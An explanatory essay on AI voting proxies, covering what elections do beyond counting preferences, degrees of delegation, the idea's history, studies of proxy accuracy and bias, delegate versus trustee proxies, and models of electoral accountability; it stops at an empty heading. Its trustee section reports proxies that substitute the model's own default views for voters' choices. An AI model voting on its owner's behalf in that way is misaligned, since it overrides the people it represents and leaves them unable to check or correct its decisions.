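# What elections do besides adding up preferences, and what AI voting proxies might lose

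## What elections do and what an AI voting proxy is

An AI voting proxy, or proxy, is software that predicts a particular citizen's political choices and may advise the citizen how to vote or cast the vote for them. Using proxies in public elections is still only a proposal, but there is some support for giving political work to machines. *The Perfect Politician*, by the philosopher Theodore Lechterman, reports that 51% of Europeans in a 2021 global survey by researchers at IE University in Spain favoured replacing at least some politicians with AI. A proxy would automate the voter's role instead. Whether software can replace a person's vote depends on what voting does.

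### Voting as a measurement

Political theorists use the term "aggregative view of democracy" for the idea that votes measure preferences and do nothing else. On this view, as Lechterman sums it up, a political system should find out accurately what people want, combine their wants fairly, and satisfy them. Similarly, in their book *Rewiring Democracy*, security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders describe democracy as an "information system" that turns what individuals want into policy for the whole group. Eubanks (2025) quotes and rejects this description in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, her review of the book for *Nature*.

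On the aggregative view, an election applies a counting rule, such as majority voting, to citizens' preferences to produce a result. If this view is right and software could predict exactly how every citizen would vote, applying the same rule to the predictions would give the same result. Holding the vote would then be pointless, because it would take money and people's time and add no information.

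The predictor need not even be perfect. Imagine a town of 1,000 voters in which 520 want a new tram line and 480 do not. Only 600 turn out, the opponents are keener, and the tram loses by 290 to 310. Now let software guess all 1,000 preferences and get each one right 95% of the time, with its errors falling at random. On average it will record 518 votes for the tram: 494 supporters whom it reads correctly and 24 opponents whom it misreads. The error-prone machine has reported the town's wishes better than the real vote did. (If its errors lean to one side the advantage can disappear, so accuracy still matters a great deal.)

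One defense of ballots is that elections do more than measure preferences. Eubanks argues that people form their preferences in the course of governing themselves, so there is no finished set of preferences for a machine to read. The other defense is that predictors will never be accurate enough to replace ballots, which seems likely to be wrong.

### What else an election does

Accountability means that officeholders expect to gain or lose office according to how they act. A mayor has the roads salted in January partly because she faces the voters in May. Voters can discipline her by sanctioning, which means voting her out for bad conduct, or by selection, which means choosing someone who seems likely to act well from the start. Much of the effect comes months before the election, because the mayor acts on her guess about what voters will notice and object to. A change in who or what casts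 the votes could therefore affect her conduct even if every election result stayed the same.

Elections also let voters remove governments without violence. A British prime minister who clearly loses a general election usually leaves Downing Street the next day, and the army plays no part. This peaceful removal would be valuable even if voters chose governments no better than chance.

Elections also play a part in preference formation, the process by which people come to hold, change and justify their views. A man with no settled opinion on a hospital merger might hear from a neighbour who is a nurse at the hospital, go to a public meeting, argue about the merger at home, and vote in June for what he would have opposed in March. A proxy trained on his March opinions would have predicted his vote wrongly. Worse, a proxy that decided for him in March might have left him with no reason to go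 to the meeting.

Losers' consent is the acceptance of an election result by people who voted against it. For example, a shopkeeper whose party has lost keeps paying her taxes because her party had a fair chance to win and will get another. Her belief that the government deserves acceptance is called perceived legitimacy, while normative legitimacy is the government's actual right to rule. One can exist without the other, since undetected fraud may destroy a government's right to rule without changing her belief.

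Finally, voting gives people equal public standing. A bank's owner and its night cleaner each get one ballot, at the same polling station, in view of their neighbours. Some philosophers argue that voting also gives people self-rule, because laws we helped make are ours in a way that equally good laws from elsewhere would not be. Lechterman doubts that anyone knows how much weight that interest should carry against large gains in justice.

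He also gives a reason not to treat this list as decisive. Suppose an AI governed by its own judgement and reliably did it better than people can. Those who value democracy for its results would have to welcome it. Those who value democracy as a form of equality might also have little objection, because a machine is not a fellow citizen ruling over the rest. A proxy, tied to one person's views, is much more modest, but we still have to ask whether each function needs a human voter, and if so for what.

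### Five degrees of delegation

"AI voting" covers arrangements that have little in common. The useful way to sort them is by how much the citizen hands over.

1. Forecasting for others. A campaign tests a slogan on simulated voters, or a newspaper estimates how the public would vote on a bill. The real votes stay where they were.
2. Advising the voter. In Carnegie Council's *Future Politics, with Jamie Susskind* (2018), an interview, the barrister and author Jamie Susskind imagines an app that explains the issues of the day and, from the data it holds on its user, suggests which outcome might be in that user's interest. Simple websites that match people to candidates after a few questions already exist.
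3. Casting after the voter confirms. The software fills in the choice and waits for approval. César Hidalgo, a physicist who proposed personal political bots in a 2018 TED talk, included a setting in which the bot asks its owner before every decision.
4. Casting on standing authority. Hidalgo's users could also leave the bot on autopilot. Schneier and Sanders describe a mixture in AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book: the proxy votes alone where its owner's record makes the answer clear, and asks where it does not.
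5. Replacing ballots with predictions. Nobody votes, and the state acts on what the software calculates. University of St.Gallen's *Let the data decide*, an appeal addressed to Switzerland, leans this way, arguing that occasional voting no longer suits people who run their daily lives by smartphone.

AI voting proxies differ most clearly in what happens when the citizen does nothing. If the software needs her confirmation, it casts no vote. If it has standing authority, it votes anyway, though she can still withdraw that authority. If predictions have replaced ballots, she has nothing to withdraw. These distinctions will blur in practice, because someone who approves two hundred recommendations with a single tap has formally confirmed each one but has in effect given the proxy standing authority.

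It also matters whether a proxy votes on bills or chooses officeholders. Most of the proposals have proxies voting on bills. In *Augmented Democracy*, a set of answers to questions about his talk, Hidalgo says many people who took part in a Twitter poll on the idea wrongly thought the bot would pick a politician for them, which he calls very far from what he meant. If proxies vote on bills, citizens have fewer officeholders to punish or reward, or the officeholders can blame the bots. If proxies choose between candidates, the officeholders remain, but it is unclear whether they would still fear the voters.

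### Where the idea came from

Computers were first used in elections to forecast results. In 1952 the CBS television network used a UNIVAC machine to predict the winner of the presidential race, as Digital Trends recounts. Three years later Isaac Asimov published "Franchise", a short story in which a forecast replaces the election. In passages quoted by TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, an impatient public first accepts machines that project the result from a few early votes, and eventually a giant computer called Multivac needs hardly any. Multivac still cannot measure some social influences. According to the economist Tyler Cowen's summary in Marginal Revolution's *My Politico piece on Isaac Asimov and the ideologies of the future* (2013), it therefore picks one representative citizen and asks him things like what he thinks of the price of eggs. The man, Norman Muller, never chooses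 a candidate. He is still proud that the nation has exercised its franchise through him, so the election seems legitimate to him though there is very little to justify that.

Campaigns took up simulation within a few years. In the spring of 1960, a firm called Simulmatics, which drew on social scientists from MIT, Yale and Columbia, helped John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign test strategies on artificial voters. The firm used surveys of more than 100,000 people to define 480 types of voter, such as "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", according to The Saturday Evening Post's *The People Machine* (2018). The researchers also sorted political issues into 52 clusters, according to History News Network. Kennedy's staff mainly wanted to know whether his Catholicism would lose him the election, and Simulmatics answered that the worst of the damage had already happened. When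 the public learned of the "People Machine" after his victory, the reaction was almost universal condemnation, according to Computer History Museum's *The People Machine*.

The CIA's journal published a similar idea in 1962. In *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, Clotworthy wanted to "bypass the voter himself" and forecast foreign elections from coffee harvests, bullfight attendance or refrigerator sales. He compared people to gas molecules, which are erratic individually but regular in large numbers. In all these schemes, the predictions belonged to someone other than the voter, who got nothing from them.

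Hidalgo's citizens would instead own their bots. Each would train a personal agent on data she chose to give it, pick its prediction algorithm from an open marketplace, correct its mistakes, and withdraw her data at any time. Susskind's book *Future Politics*, also from 2018, considers a more centralised possibility that he calls data democracy. As Lechterman describes it, a single system would collect data on everyday life, from travel and purchases to metabolic rates, and turn it into a continuously updated profile of public opinion for politicians to use. Lechterman objects that such data reflect our binges and impulse buys more accurately than our values. This objection is weaker against Hidalgo's version because the owner can overrule the bot, although he too would let it learn from reading habits and shopping.

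Hidalgo thought the technology of the day was nowhere near ready. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, have changed that. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis that includes work done with Hidalgo, adapted off-the-shelf models to predict which proposals Brazilian volunteers preferred from the programmes of the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted these preferences better than the assumption that people always back their own side's policies. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, returned to the full political proposal, in which every citizen would have an agent that votes on every piece of legislation and would decide how much freedom to give it. Lavi admits that the plan is close to paradoxical, because it needs powerful people to set the system up and then step aside.

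### The case for proxies

The best argument for AI voting proxies is that citizens have too little attention to vote on everything themselves. Hidalgo points out that in the two years of the 114th US Congress, the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000, and over 300 became law. No citizen with a job can follow that many bills. Letting people vote online does not help much, because few take part. Madrid let its residents decide how to spend €30 million, but only a few proposals drew more than a few dozen votes. A Chilean site where anyone can vote on Senate bills gets a few thousand votes per bill. Hidalgo concludes that democracy has enough channels of communication but too little human attention to fill them, and a software agent can supply attention. With proxies, citizens might decide hundreds of questions that they now leave to representatives.

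Votes also convey little detail about what voters want. A voter who is libertarian on some issues and progressive on others has to choose one candidate's whole platform. Referendums are more specific but usually offer only yes or no, so a popular measure can fail because of its wording, and its supporters may wait years to try again. Schneier and Sanders imagine proxies continuously answering long menus of options, which would let lawmakers see where a workable compromise lies.

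Proxies could also speak for people who do not vote. Hidalgo puts median turnout over three decades at 67% in presidential elections worldwide and 42% in elections to the European Parliament. Poorer citizens often vote less, and some minorities lose in every district because of how the boundaries are drawn. The AI Frontiers excerpt argues that giving everyone an equally good proxy could remove much of that inequality. Schneier and Sanders would extend proxies to children, future generations and animals. This idea is weaker than it looks, because an animal cannot tell its proxy that it got something wrong, as a citizen can. Its proxy would be an advocate with opinions that somebody else has given it.

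In an essay in the Berggruen Institute's *Weekend Roundup*, Susskind suggests that a system that votes thousands of times a day in line with people's actual lives and values might have a better claim to be called democratic than an election every few years decided by whoever turns out. He credits the idea of constant machine voting to the computer scientist Pedro Domingos. He does not fully endorse it, and says that more democracy is not always better.

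Like other proponents, Hidalgo is cautious. He asks for unofficial, non-binding trials and says he does not want to replace existing democracies, so his request falls at the forecasting end of the scale. Schneier and Sanders make their hopes conditional on software that people can trust, and they worry that citizens who leave politics to proxies will lose the habit of taking part. Still, the proponents' case for proxies is almost entirely about measurement, meaning more signals, in more detail, from more people. On accountability, they mainly hope that better-informed governments will respond better, and they say almost nothing about removing leaders peacefully.

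All of this also assumes that governments will keep heeding votes, whoever or whatever casts them. Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that citizens influence a state openly, mainly by voting, and also without trying to, because it needs their taxes, their work and their willingness to serve as soldiers. They suspect that this dependence may do more than voting to keep governments attentive, and they expect AI to erode it. If they are right, voting would have to do more to keep governments attentive just as proxies were taking people out of it.

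Real elections fall well short on every function listed here. Votes are infrequent and convey little information, some citizens face obstacles to casting them, and safe seats protect bad officeholders. In the New York mayoral election before Hidalgo's talk, turnout was 24%, and it is hard to argue that the other three-quarters of the electorate were forming their views through the contest or consenting to its result by taking part. A proxy scheme should therefore be compared, on each function, with the election it would replace rather than with an ideal one. The assessment of proxies has to be equally realistic, since a company will have built the software, someone may hack it, and many owners will set it up once and forget it. A country considering proxies for choosing its president has much more to lose than a city considering them for its participatory budget, where the comparison is with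 Madrid's few dozen votes per proposal.

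## Test whether proxies vote as their voters would

Proponents of AI voting proxies promise that a proxy will vote as its owner would, so the first thing to test is accuracy. Researchers collect people's real choices, ask the software to predict them without seeing them, and compare the two. They measure both individual accuracy, the share of people whose choice the software predicted correctly, and aggregate accuracy, how close the predicted total comes to the real total. Voters will mostly care about individual accuracy, but the result of an election depends on the total, and a good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other.

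### How the software arrives at a vote

A proxy needs information about its voter and a model that turns that information into a vote. Proxies with the least information use only a few facts. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave a language model each voter's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and asked which presidential candidate that person would choose.

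Richer proxies draw on survey answers, past choices or an interview. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built an AI voice interviewer that talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on subjects from childhood to experiences of arrest. To predict a person's answers, they put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. Sometimes the transcript contained the answer, but more often the model had to infer it, for example that someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

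Builders can also fine-tune a model by adjusting its internal weights using many examples of real choices. None of these experiments used the reading habits and shopping records that Hidalgo wanted to feed his bots, so we can only guess how well those would work.

### Getting each person right

The experiment that Gudiño-Rosero, Umberto Grandi and Hidalgo ran in Brazil, first published in 2024, is a good early benchmark. Its 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a list of 67. The researchers fine-tuned six models on data from half of the volunteers, then used them to predict the other half's choices from their demographics and political orientation. The best model, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same candidate. Party loyalty can't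 separate two such proposals, so the models had learned more than party loyalty. All six models predicted the choices of liberal and college-educated volunteers more accurately than those of other volunteers. Some also changed their answer when the two proposals swapped places.

Park and colleagues had more information about each person and used a harder test, 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. Simulations built from demographics alone scored 60.4%, barely better. Interviews raised the score to 69.4%, and interviews combined with survey answers raised it to 72.8%. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their earlier answers only 79.5% of the time, so the realistic ceiling is well below 100%. The best simulations therefore covered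 about two-thirds of the distance between guessing the most common answer and people's agreement with their own earlier answers.

Those numbers come from a 2026 revision that runs on Claude Opus 5.5. In the 2024 version, the agents reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when retested two weeks later. That figure is still cited, for instance in *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a simulation of how Canadians would receive their government's AI strategy. The 85% is easy to misread as 85 correct answers in 100. In the revision, the same ratio for interview-based agents is about 87%, which corresponds to 69 correct answers in 100.

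In games where participants divided real money or decided whether to trust a stranger, simulations based on interviews did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone. People's accounts of themselves seem to predict their opinions better than they predict their behaviour when something is at stake. It is unclear whether voting on one's own property tax is more like stating an opinion or making a choice with money at stake.

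Votes in presidential elections are easier to predict than votes in participatory budgeting because ideology largely determines them. In *Generative AI voting* (2024; journal version in *EPJ Data Science*, February 2026), Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras simulated more than 50,000 voters in 363 elections, built from three US presidential contests and a 2023 participatory budget in the Swiss town of Aarau. Simulated and real votes agreed 84.5% of the time in the two-candidate presidential races. In Aarau, where residents could divide ten points among 33 projects, agreement averaged 5.7%, and 28% in a survey version held before the vote.

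The models were from the generation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, and newer ones would probably do better. But the same models did well on the presidential races, so most of the gap must come from the ballot. This weakens the case for trying proxies first on participatory budgets, where mistakes do less harm, because proxies are also much worse at voting on them.

Letting owners check and correct their proxies may not be enough to make the proxies vote as they would. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK each help write and refine an agent to speak for them on household energy. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well, and some thought it put their preferences better than they could. But when Fell gave the people and their agents the same new scenarios separately, their answers matched only some of the time, and the agents' answers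 were more similar to one another and more decisive than the people's. The sample is small, but the problem could also arise in voting, because many ballot questions, like energy tariffs, are subjects on which few people have settled views. An owner with no firm opinion may take whatever the proxy says to be her own view.

Accuracy also depends on how much owners are willing to tell their proxies. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Chen, Huang and Luo, 2025) models the view a proxy expresses as, on average, λ × (the owner's real view) + (1 − λ) × (the model's default view), where λ rises from 0 to 1 as the owner reveals more. If a voter's support for public transport is 80 on a 100-point scale, the model's default is 50, and she has revealed enough for λ to be 0.4, her proxy will express a view of 62 on average. A neighbour at 50 is represented accurately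 on average without telling the proxy anything. Voters whose views differ most from the default therefore have to reveal the most to be represented accurately. In the paper's model, people who disagree with each other reveal more, because each wants to stop the other's proxy from pulling the decision away. People who agree reveal less, because each relies on the others to do it.

### Getting the total right

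As in the tram vote, individual mistakes can cancel out. Suppose 52% of a town's 100,000 voters back the mayor, and the proxies misread 15% of voters on each side. She keeps 44,200 of her 52,000 supporters and gains 7,200 votes from misread opponents, so she still wins with 51,400 votes, or 51.4%. An error rate of e on both sides multiplies her margin above 50% by (1 − 2e), here 0.7, which reduces it from 2 points to 1.4. Equal error rates shrink a lead but cannot reverse it unless the proxies are wrong more often than right.

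If the proxies instead misread 20% of her supporters and 10% of her opponents, she keeps 41,600 supporters, gains 4,800 opponents, and loses with 46,400 votes, or 46.4%. Yet the proxies were right about 84.8% of the voters, practically the same as before. A much smaller imbalance would also beat her. If overall accuracy stays at 85%, she loses once the proxies misread more than about 16.4% of her supporters and fewer than 13.5% of her opponents. A town clerk who knows only that a system is 85% accurate therefore knows very little about whether it would pick the right mayor.

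Qi and colleagues checked how lopsided the errors are in practice, using respondents to the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, who had reported voting for one of the two main candidates in 2012, 2016 or 2020. For 2020, Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted 84.8% of 5,141 votes correctly, the same figure as in the town. Its total was off by only 3.1 points, but it put the Democratic share 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, making the gap between them more than three times its real size. Among voters with no more than a high school education, it put the share 10.8 points too low. The model made errors in the same directions in all three elections, as did a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, for men and for the less educated.

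Joe Biden won about 52.3% of the two-party popular vote in 2020. The model undercounted Democratic men by far more than it overcounted Democratic women, so it underestimated his share. An error of that size in the real count would have given Donald Trump the popular vote.

Two obvious fixes did not work. Asking Claude five times and taking the majority changed almost nothing, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of respondents. Telling it to avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community raised its error for Native American respondents from 12.4 points to 25.8, though both figures are rough because there were only 89 such respondents. Leaving facts out of the profile sometimes helped. Omitting gender cut the largest error between men and women by 42% and barely changed overall accuracy. But omitting race moved the prediction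 for Black voters from within a point of the truth to 18.5 points too low. A builder would have to check predictions against real votes to learn which facts to leave out.

Park and colleagues found a similar exaggeration in opinions, with simulated people's attitudes following their ideology more closely than real people's do. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 in real answers, 0.38 in simulations built from interviews and surveys, and 0.57 in simulations built from demographics. Proxies were meant to serve voters with mixed views better than a party platform does, but those are the voters whose views the software is most likely to make more uniformly partisan.

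In other countries, the accuracy of simulated totals has been mixed. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), GPT-4o models given Czech voters' sociodemographic profiles came about as close to the 2021 parliamentary result as the late opinion polls had. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) reports much less accurate totals from agents based on the survey records of 498 participants in South Korea's 2017 consultation on whether to finish two nuclear reactors. Among the real participants who took a side at the outset, 57% wanted to resume construction. Four models put the figure for the same people at 29%, 43%, 47% and 70%.

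It is hard to know how much to trust the accurate totals, because the elections were already over. If a model was trained on text from after 2021, its training data may include the Czech result, and the same goes for every American election in these studies. A proxy voting on next month's school bond won't have the result in its training data.

The technique does look useful for stretching a small poll, though. In Brazil, the choices of a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to roughly 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the group, the gain shrank to between 7 and 10 percentage points. That is a good result for forecasting, where a mistake might embarrass a campaign or a newspaper, but a system that casts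 votes has to meet a higher standard.

### Getting the same decision

If the purpose of a vote is to produce a decision, perhaps we should judge a proxy by the decision that results. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach. They consider defining a good representative as an exact clone, which behaves as the person would in every situation. They find this definition too strict, because many differences, such as word choice, don't affect the decision, but also too loose, because small differences can build up over several rounds of discussion.

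Their test compares outcomes instead. It runs a decision procedure once with the real people and once with their representatives, then compares how much each person would value the two results. The score is the largest gap between E[Q(outcome with the people)] and E[Q(outcome with the representatives)] over a chosen set of procedures τ and ways of valuing outcomes Q, where E is the average over many runs. A lower score means the representatives are more faithful.

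By this definition, proxies that misread 15% of the voters on each side in the town are perfectly faithful in the mayoral race, because the mayor still wins. If the same proxies elected a council by proportional representation, the mayor's party could lose a seat because its vote share fell by 0.6 of a percentage point. Whether proxies are faithful therefore depends on the voting rule.

Jarrett and colleagues tested the idea on data from groups of three to five people in the UK. Each person wrote an opinion on a political question, such as whether to adopt a universal basic income. A language model drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticised the draft, and the model revised it. The researchers fine-tuned models on earlier critiques, then had them write critiques on behalf of people who were not in the training data. The final statements were worse for the participants when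 models without this training replaced one person's critique or everyone's, but little or no worse when fine-tuned models did. The researchers used another model to estimate how much people would have liked each statement and did not ask the participants themselves. The participants also still wrote their own opening opinions.

The researchers also had a large language model compare the final statements with the originals. When only one critique had been replaced, the scores on this measure were roughly the same whichever model had written the replacement, probably because the drafting model tended to ignore outliers. A poor representative can therefore look faithful when the procedure gives little weight to any one individual.

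The same worry applies to the most encouraging result from Aarau. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) describes the voting rule the town used, called equal shares. Each voter controls an equal part of the budget and can spend it only on projects she voted for, and a project wins if its supporters can jointly pay for it. With 50,000 francs and 1,703 voters, each had about 29 francs, so a 3,000-franc project needed the full shares of roughly 100 people. The more usual rule funds projects in order of popularity until the money runs out.

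Although the simulated ballots in Aarau were poor individually, the winners they produced under equal shares and a related proportional rule matched the real winners 69.9% of the time on average, well above the match under the usual rule. Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fairer voting rules protect elections from AI errors. They also report that equal shares keeps 84% of its winners when 80% of the voters stay at home. If the results change so little when most voters are absent, they will also change little when proxies vote inaccurately. This robustness is a reason to like the rule, but it makes the match with the real winners weak evidence that the proxies understood their voters.

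Their finding on abstainers is more interesting. They removed the ballots of voters who resembled typical non-voters (low engagement, poor digital skills or distrust of institutions) and checked how the winning projects changed. They then added AI ballots and measured how far these restored the original winners. In a group of 252 voters, proxies for 94 of the 126 with low engagement recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the original result than proxies for randomly chosen voters. Proxies for likely abstainers mostly restored projects that had wrongly dropped out, while proxies for random voters mostly removed projects that had wrongly got in.

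This supports the hope that proxies could speak for people who do not vote. But all of these "abstainers" had voted, which is how the researchers knew what they wanted. People who actually don't vote may differ from voters who resemble them. Majumdar and colleagues also exclude anyone who abstains on purpose, and say they are not advocating AI as a substitute for people who choose not to vote. They found that active, engaged voters were the hardest to replace.

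If proxies argue with each other before deciding, the result can depend on more than how accurately each one holds its voter's views. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 simulated discussions in which agents divided a budget on behalf of invented people. An agent told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative moved the result closer to the wishes of the person it represented. Influence also depended on the underlying model. Of the five tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most and Mistral Large the least. Two citizens with equally accurate proxies could therefore have unequal influence on the result.

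### Delegates and trustees

All of these tests assume that a proxy should vote as its owner would. Political theorists call a representative who does this a delegate. A trustee instead uses their own judgement about what is best for the people they represent. Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of the trustee in his 1774 speech to the voters of Bristol, telling them that "your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Many people would like software to use some judgement of this kind on their behalf. A voter who hates petrol taxes and worries about her grandchildren might want a proxy that gives more weight to the long term than she sometimes does.

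In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) generated 100 fictional American voters and had four models vote for them on policy questions. In the delegate version, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the main trustee version, it scored how well off the person would be under "yes" and under "no", from 0 to 100, for each of the next six five-year periods. It then multiplied each period's score by α, a number between 0 and 1, once for every earlier period, added up the results, and voted for the option with the higher total. A higher α gives the future more weight.

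Whoever sets α can decide the trustee's vote, even when the voter and the scores stay the same. Suppose a fuel tax scores 30 for a voter in the first five years and 60 in every later period, while having no tax scores 50 in every period. With α at 0.2, "yes" totals about 45 and "no" about 62, so the trustee votes against the tax. With α at 1, "yes" totals 330 and "no" 300, so it votes for the tax.

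On questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination or cutting carbon emissions, long-term trustees sided with the experts more often than delegates did. Support for limits on emissions rose from 75% among delegates to nearly 100% among trustees. On contested questions, trustees moved towards the opinions the model gave when it had no voter to represent, which leaned liberal. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% among delegates to 92% among trustees.

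The shift varied widely between groups. On contested questions, delegates for Republican voters agreed with the model's default 19% of the time, and long-term trustees for the same voters agreed 62% of the time. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% for people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000. The experiment shows whose votes would change most if a company quietly switched its proxies between the two roles. Because the voters are fictional, it cannot show whether the trustees served anyone's real interests or whether the delegates were accurate.

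Trusteeship also makes mistakes much harder to catch. If a delegate votes for a tax, its owner can object that she would never have voted for it, and she is the authority on that. If she makes the same objection to a trustee's vote, the trustee's maker can always answer that she has misjudged her own interests. This seems a strong reason to make delegation the default in public elections, and to let only the owner change that setting.

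Matching a voter's policy views to a party is different from predicting their vote, a distinction that matters for software that only gives advice. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) compared a language model's advice to German voters with a formula that picked the closest party according to expert ratings. The two agreed for just under 70% of voters. The language model recommended the far-right AfD much more often than the formula did, and hardly ever recommended the left-wing parties Die Linke and BSW. Neither method predicts how anyone would vote. Liberties, a European civil rights group, found that chatbots asked for voting advice largely ignored tactical voting, local contests and possible coalitions. A voter may prefer a small party but vote for a larger one because the small one will miss the threshold for seats. A good delegate has to copy that decision, even though a test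 of policy agreement would count it as an error.

### What accuracy leaves open

Suppose the town's proxies eventually pass all these tests, matching all 100,000 voters as delegates and giving the mayor exactly 52%. The researchers could establish this only by comparing the proxies' votes with the voters' own choices, which people made after hearing the campaign and arguing about it, knowing that their ballots would count. If the proxies then take over, the comparison is with the last electorate that voted for itself, so some people would have to keep voting by hand to provide a current comparison, as in a sample audit. Even a perfect match with what people now want wouldn't show whether they had thought about it as they would have for a real vote.

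The match is also no evidence of how the mayor will behave. She may have salted the roads for years because she feared the voters, and she may stop if she thinks she can satisfy or tamper with the software more easily. The 48% who opposed her may refuse to accept a defeat that a machine calculated, even if it calculated correctly. An accuracy score compares the proxies' votes with the voters' own, and both would be the same whether or not any of this happened. Jarrett and colleagues built their representatives to simulate decisions and do not offer them as substitutes for human accountability.

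## Check that voters can still punish and reward officeholders

The mayor salts the roads because she expects a better chance of reelection after a winter of clear roads than after a winter of accidents. If AI voting proxies cast the votes, her incentive depends on how differently they would vote in those two cases. An accuracy score doesn't measure that difference, because it covers only the election that took place, in which she had one record.

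### What makes good conduct pay

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon gives two conditions for one person to be accountable to another. It must be understood that the first person is obliged to act on the second's behalf, and the second must have the power to reward or punish the first for what they do.

Robert Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973) presents an early formal model of how voters use elections to punish officeholders. The officeholder in the model cares mostly about her own income, which includes a salary and "political income", such as a share of overpayments to contractors. Voters agree about how much the government should spend, and they re-elect her only if she stays under a limit they set. She accepts the limit if the political income she gives up now is less than what she would lose next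 term by being out of office, discounted because that loss comes later. If voters set the limit too tight, she would rather take the money and leave, so in most cases she keeps some political income even under the best limit they can set. A higher salary or more frequent elections give voters more control.

In Barro's model she is sure of re-election if she behaves and sure of defeat if she does not. Real politicians deal in chances, so a more general condition for good conduct is

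R < δ × Δp × V

where R is the rent, meaning what she gains from misconduct. V is the value to her of another term, and δ is her discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward because it comes later. Δp is the difference between her chance of re-election after good conduct and her chance after misconduct.

Suppose another term is worth 100 to the mayor, her discount factor δ is 0.9, and she could gain 20 by padding a road contract. If voters would re-elect her 60% of the time after an honest term and 30% of the time after a dishonest one, padding the contract would lose her an expected 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.30) × 100 = 27. That is more than the 20 she would gain, so she stays honest. At these values, the gap between the two re-election rates must be just over 22 percentage points to deter her. AI proxies could widen or narrow that gap.

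| Who casts the votes | Chance after misconduct | Chance after good conduct | Incentive to behave | Does she take the 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The voters themselves | 30% | 60% | 27 | No |
| Proxies trained on old loyalties | 42% | 50% | 7.2 | Yes |
| Proxies that follow the record closely | 20% | 70% | 45 | No |

Very few voters produce these gaps. Suppose the mayor's share of the vote typically lands within about 4 points of what she expects (a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4). A 60% chance of winning then means that she expects about 51% of the vote, and a 30% chance means about 48%. Her whole incentive to stay honest comes from the three voters in a hundred who switch sides because of the contract. With the loyal proxies, fewer than one in a hundred switches. Proxies could predict 97 voters in 100 correctly and still fail to deter her from stealing, if the three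 they got wrong were the ones who would have turned against her.

If she cannot run again, the incentive in the formula is zero, because her conduct cannot change her chance of re-election. Barro suggests that parties may partly solve this by rewarding good behaviour with appointments after she leaves office.

### Judging by results

Barro assumed that voters can see what the government does. John Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) drops that assumption. In his model, the officeholder first learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how much effort to make. Voters see only the result, which is effort multiplied by conditions, so clear roads might mean a diligent mayor or a mild winter. They re-elect her if results reach a certain cutoff. If the cutoff is too high, she gives up and takes what she can, and if it is too low, she makes less effort than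 she could. In Ferejohn's simplest case, where conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between terrible and excellent, the best cutoff gets her to make an effort only when conditions are in the better half of that range, and she accepts defeat the rest of the time.

Ferejohn had voters hold the cutoff constant, but Gieczewski and Li (2023) show in a comment on his paper that voters do better by starting strict and becoming more lenient over time, which gets more effort out of the officeholder in the early years.

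Ferejohn's result about divided voters matters more for proxies. Each voter cares only about their own share of what the government delivers, and votes to reelect the officeholder only if that share meets a cutoff the voter has set. She needs just a majority, so she satisfies whichever majority demands the least. Say three residents demand 10, 8 and 6. She gives the second and third what they ask and the first nothing, so the first would have done better to ask for 7. Then the second would get nothing and should have asked for less, and so on down. The only stable outcome is that everyone demands nothing, and she delivers nothing and stays in office. The voters regain control if they all judge her by the total she delivers to the town. Ferejohn thought this might explain why survey researchers kept finding people who voted more on the state of the country than on their own finances.

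If a voter judges mayors by the state of the town, a proxy that copies the voter will too, but a proxy that works out which candidate would leave the voter better off will not. The trustee models that Fulay and colleagues tested scored each policy by how well off one person would be under it. That may be a sensible way to judge a fuel tax, but if a whole town used it to choose a mayor, it would recreate Ferejohn's auction, and the software could lower voters' demands much faster than people can.

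### Choosing good people instead

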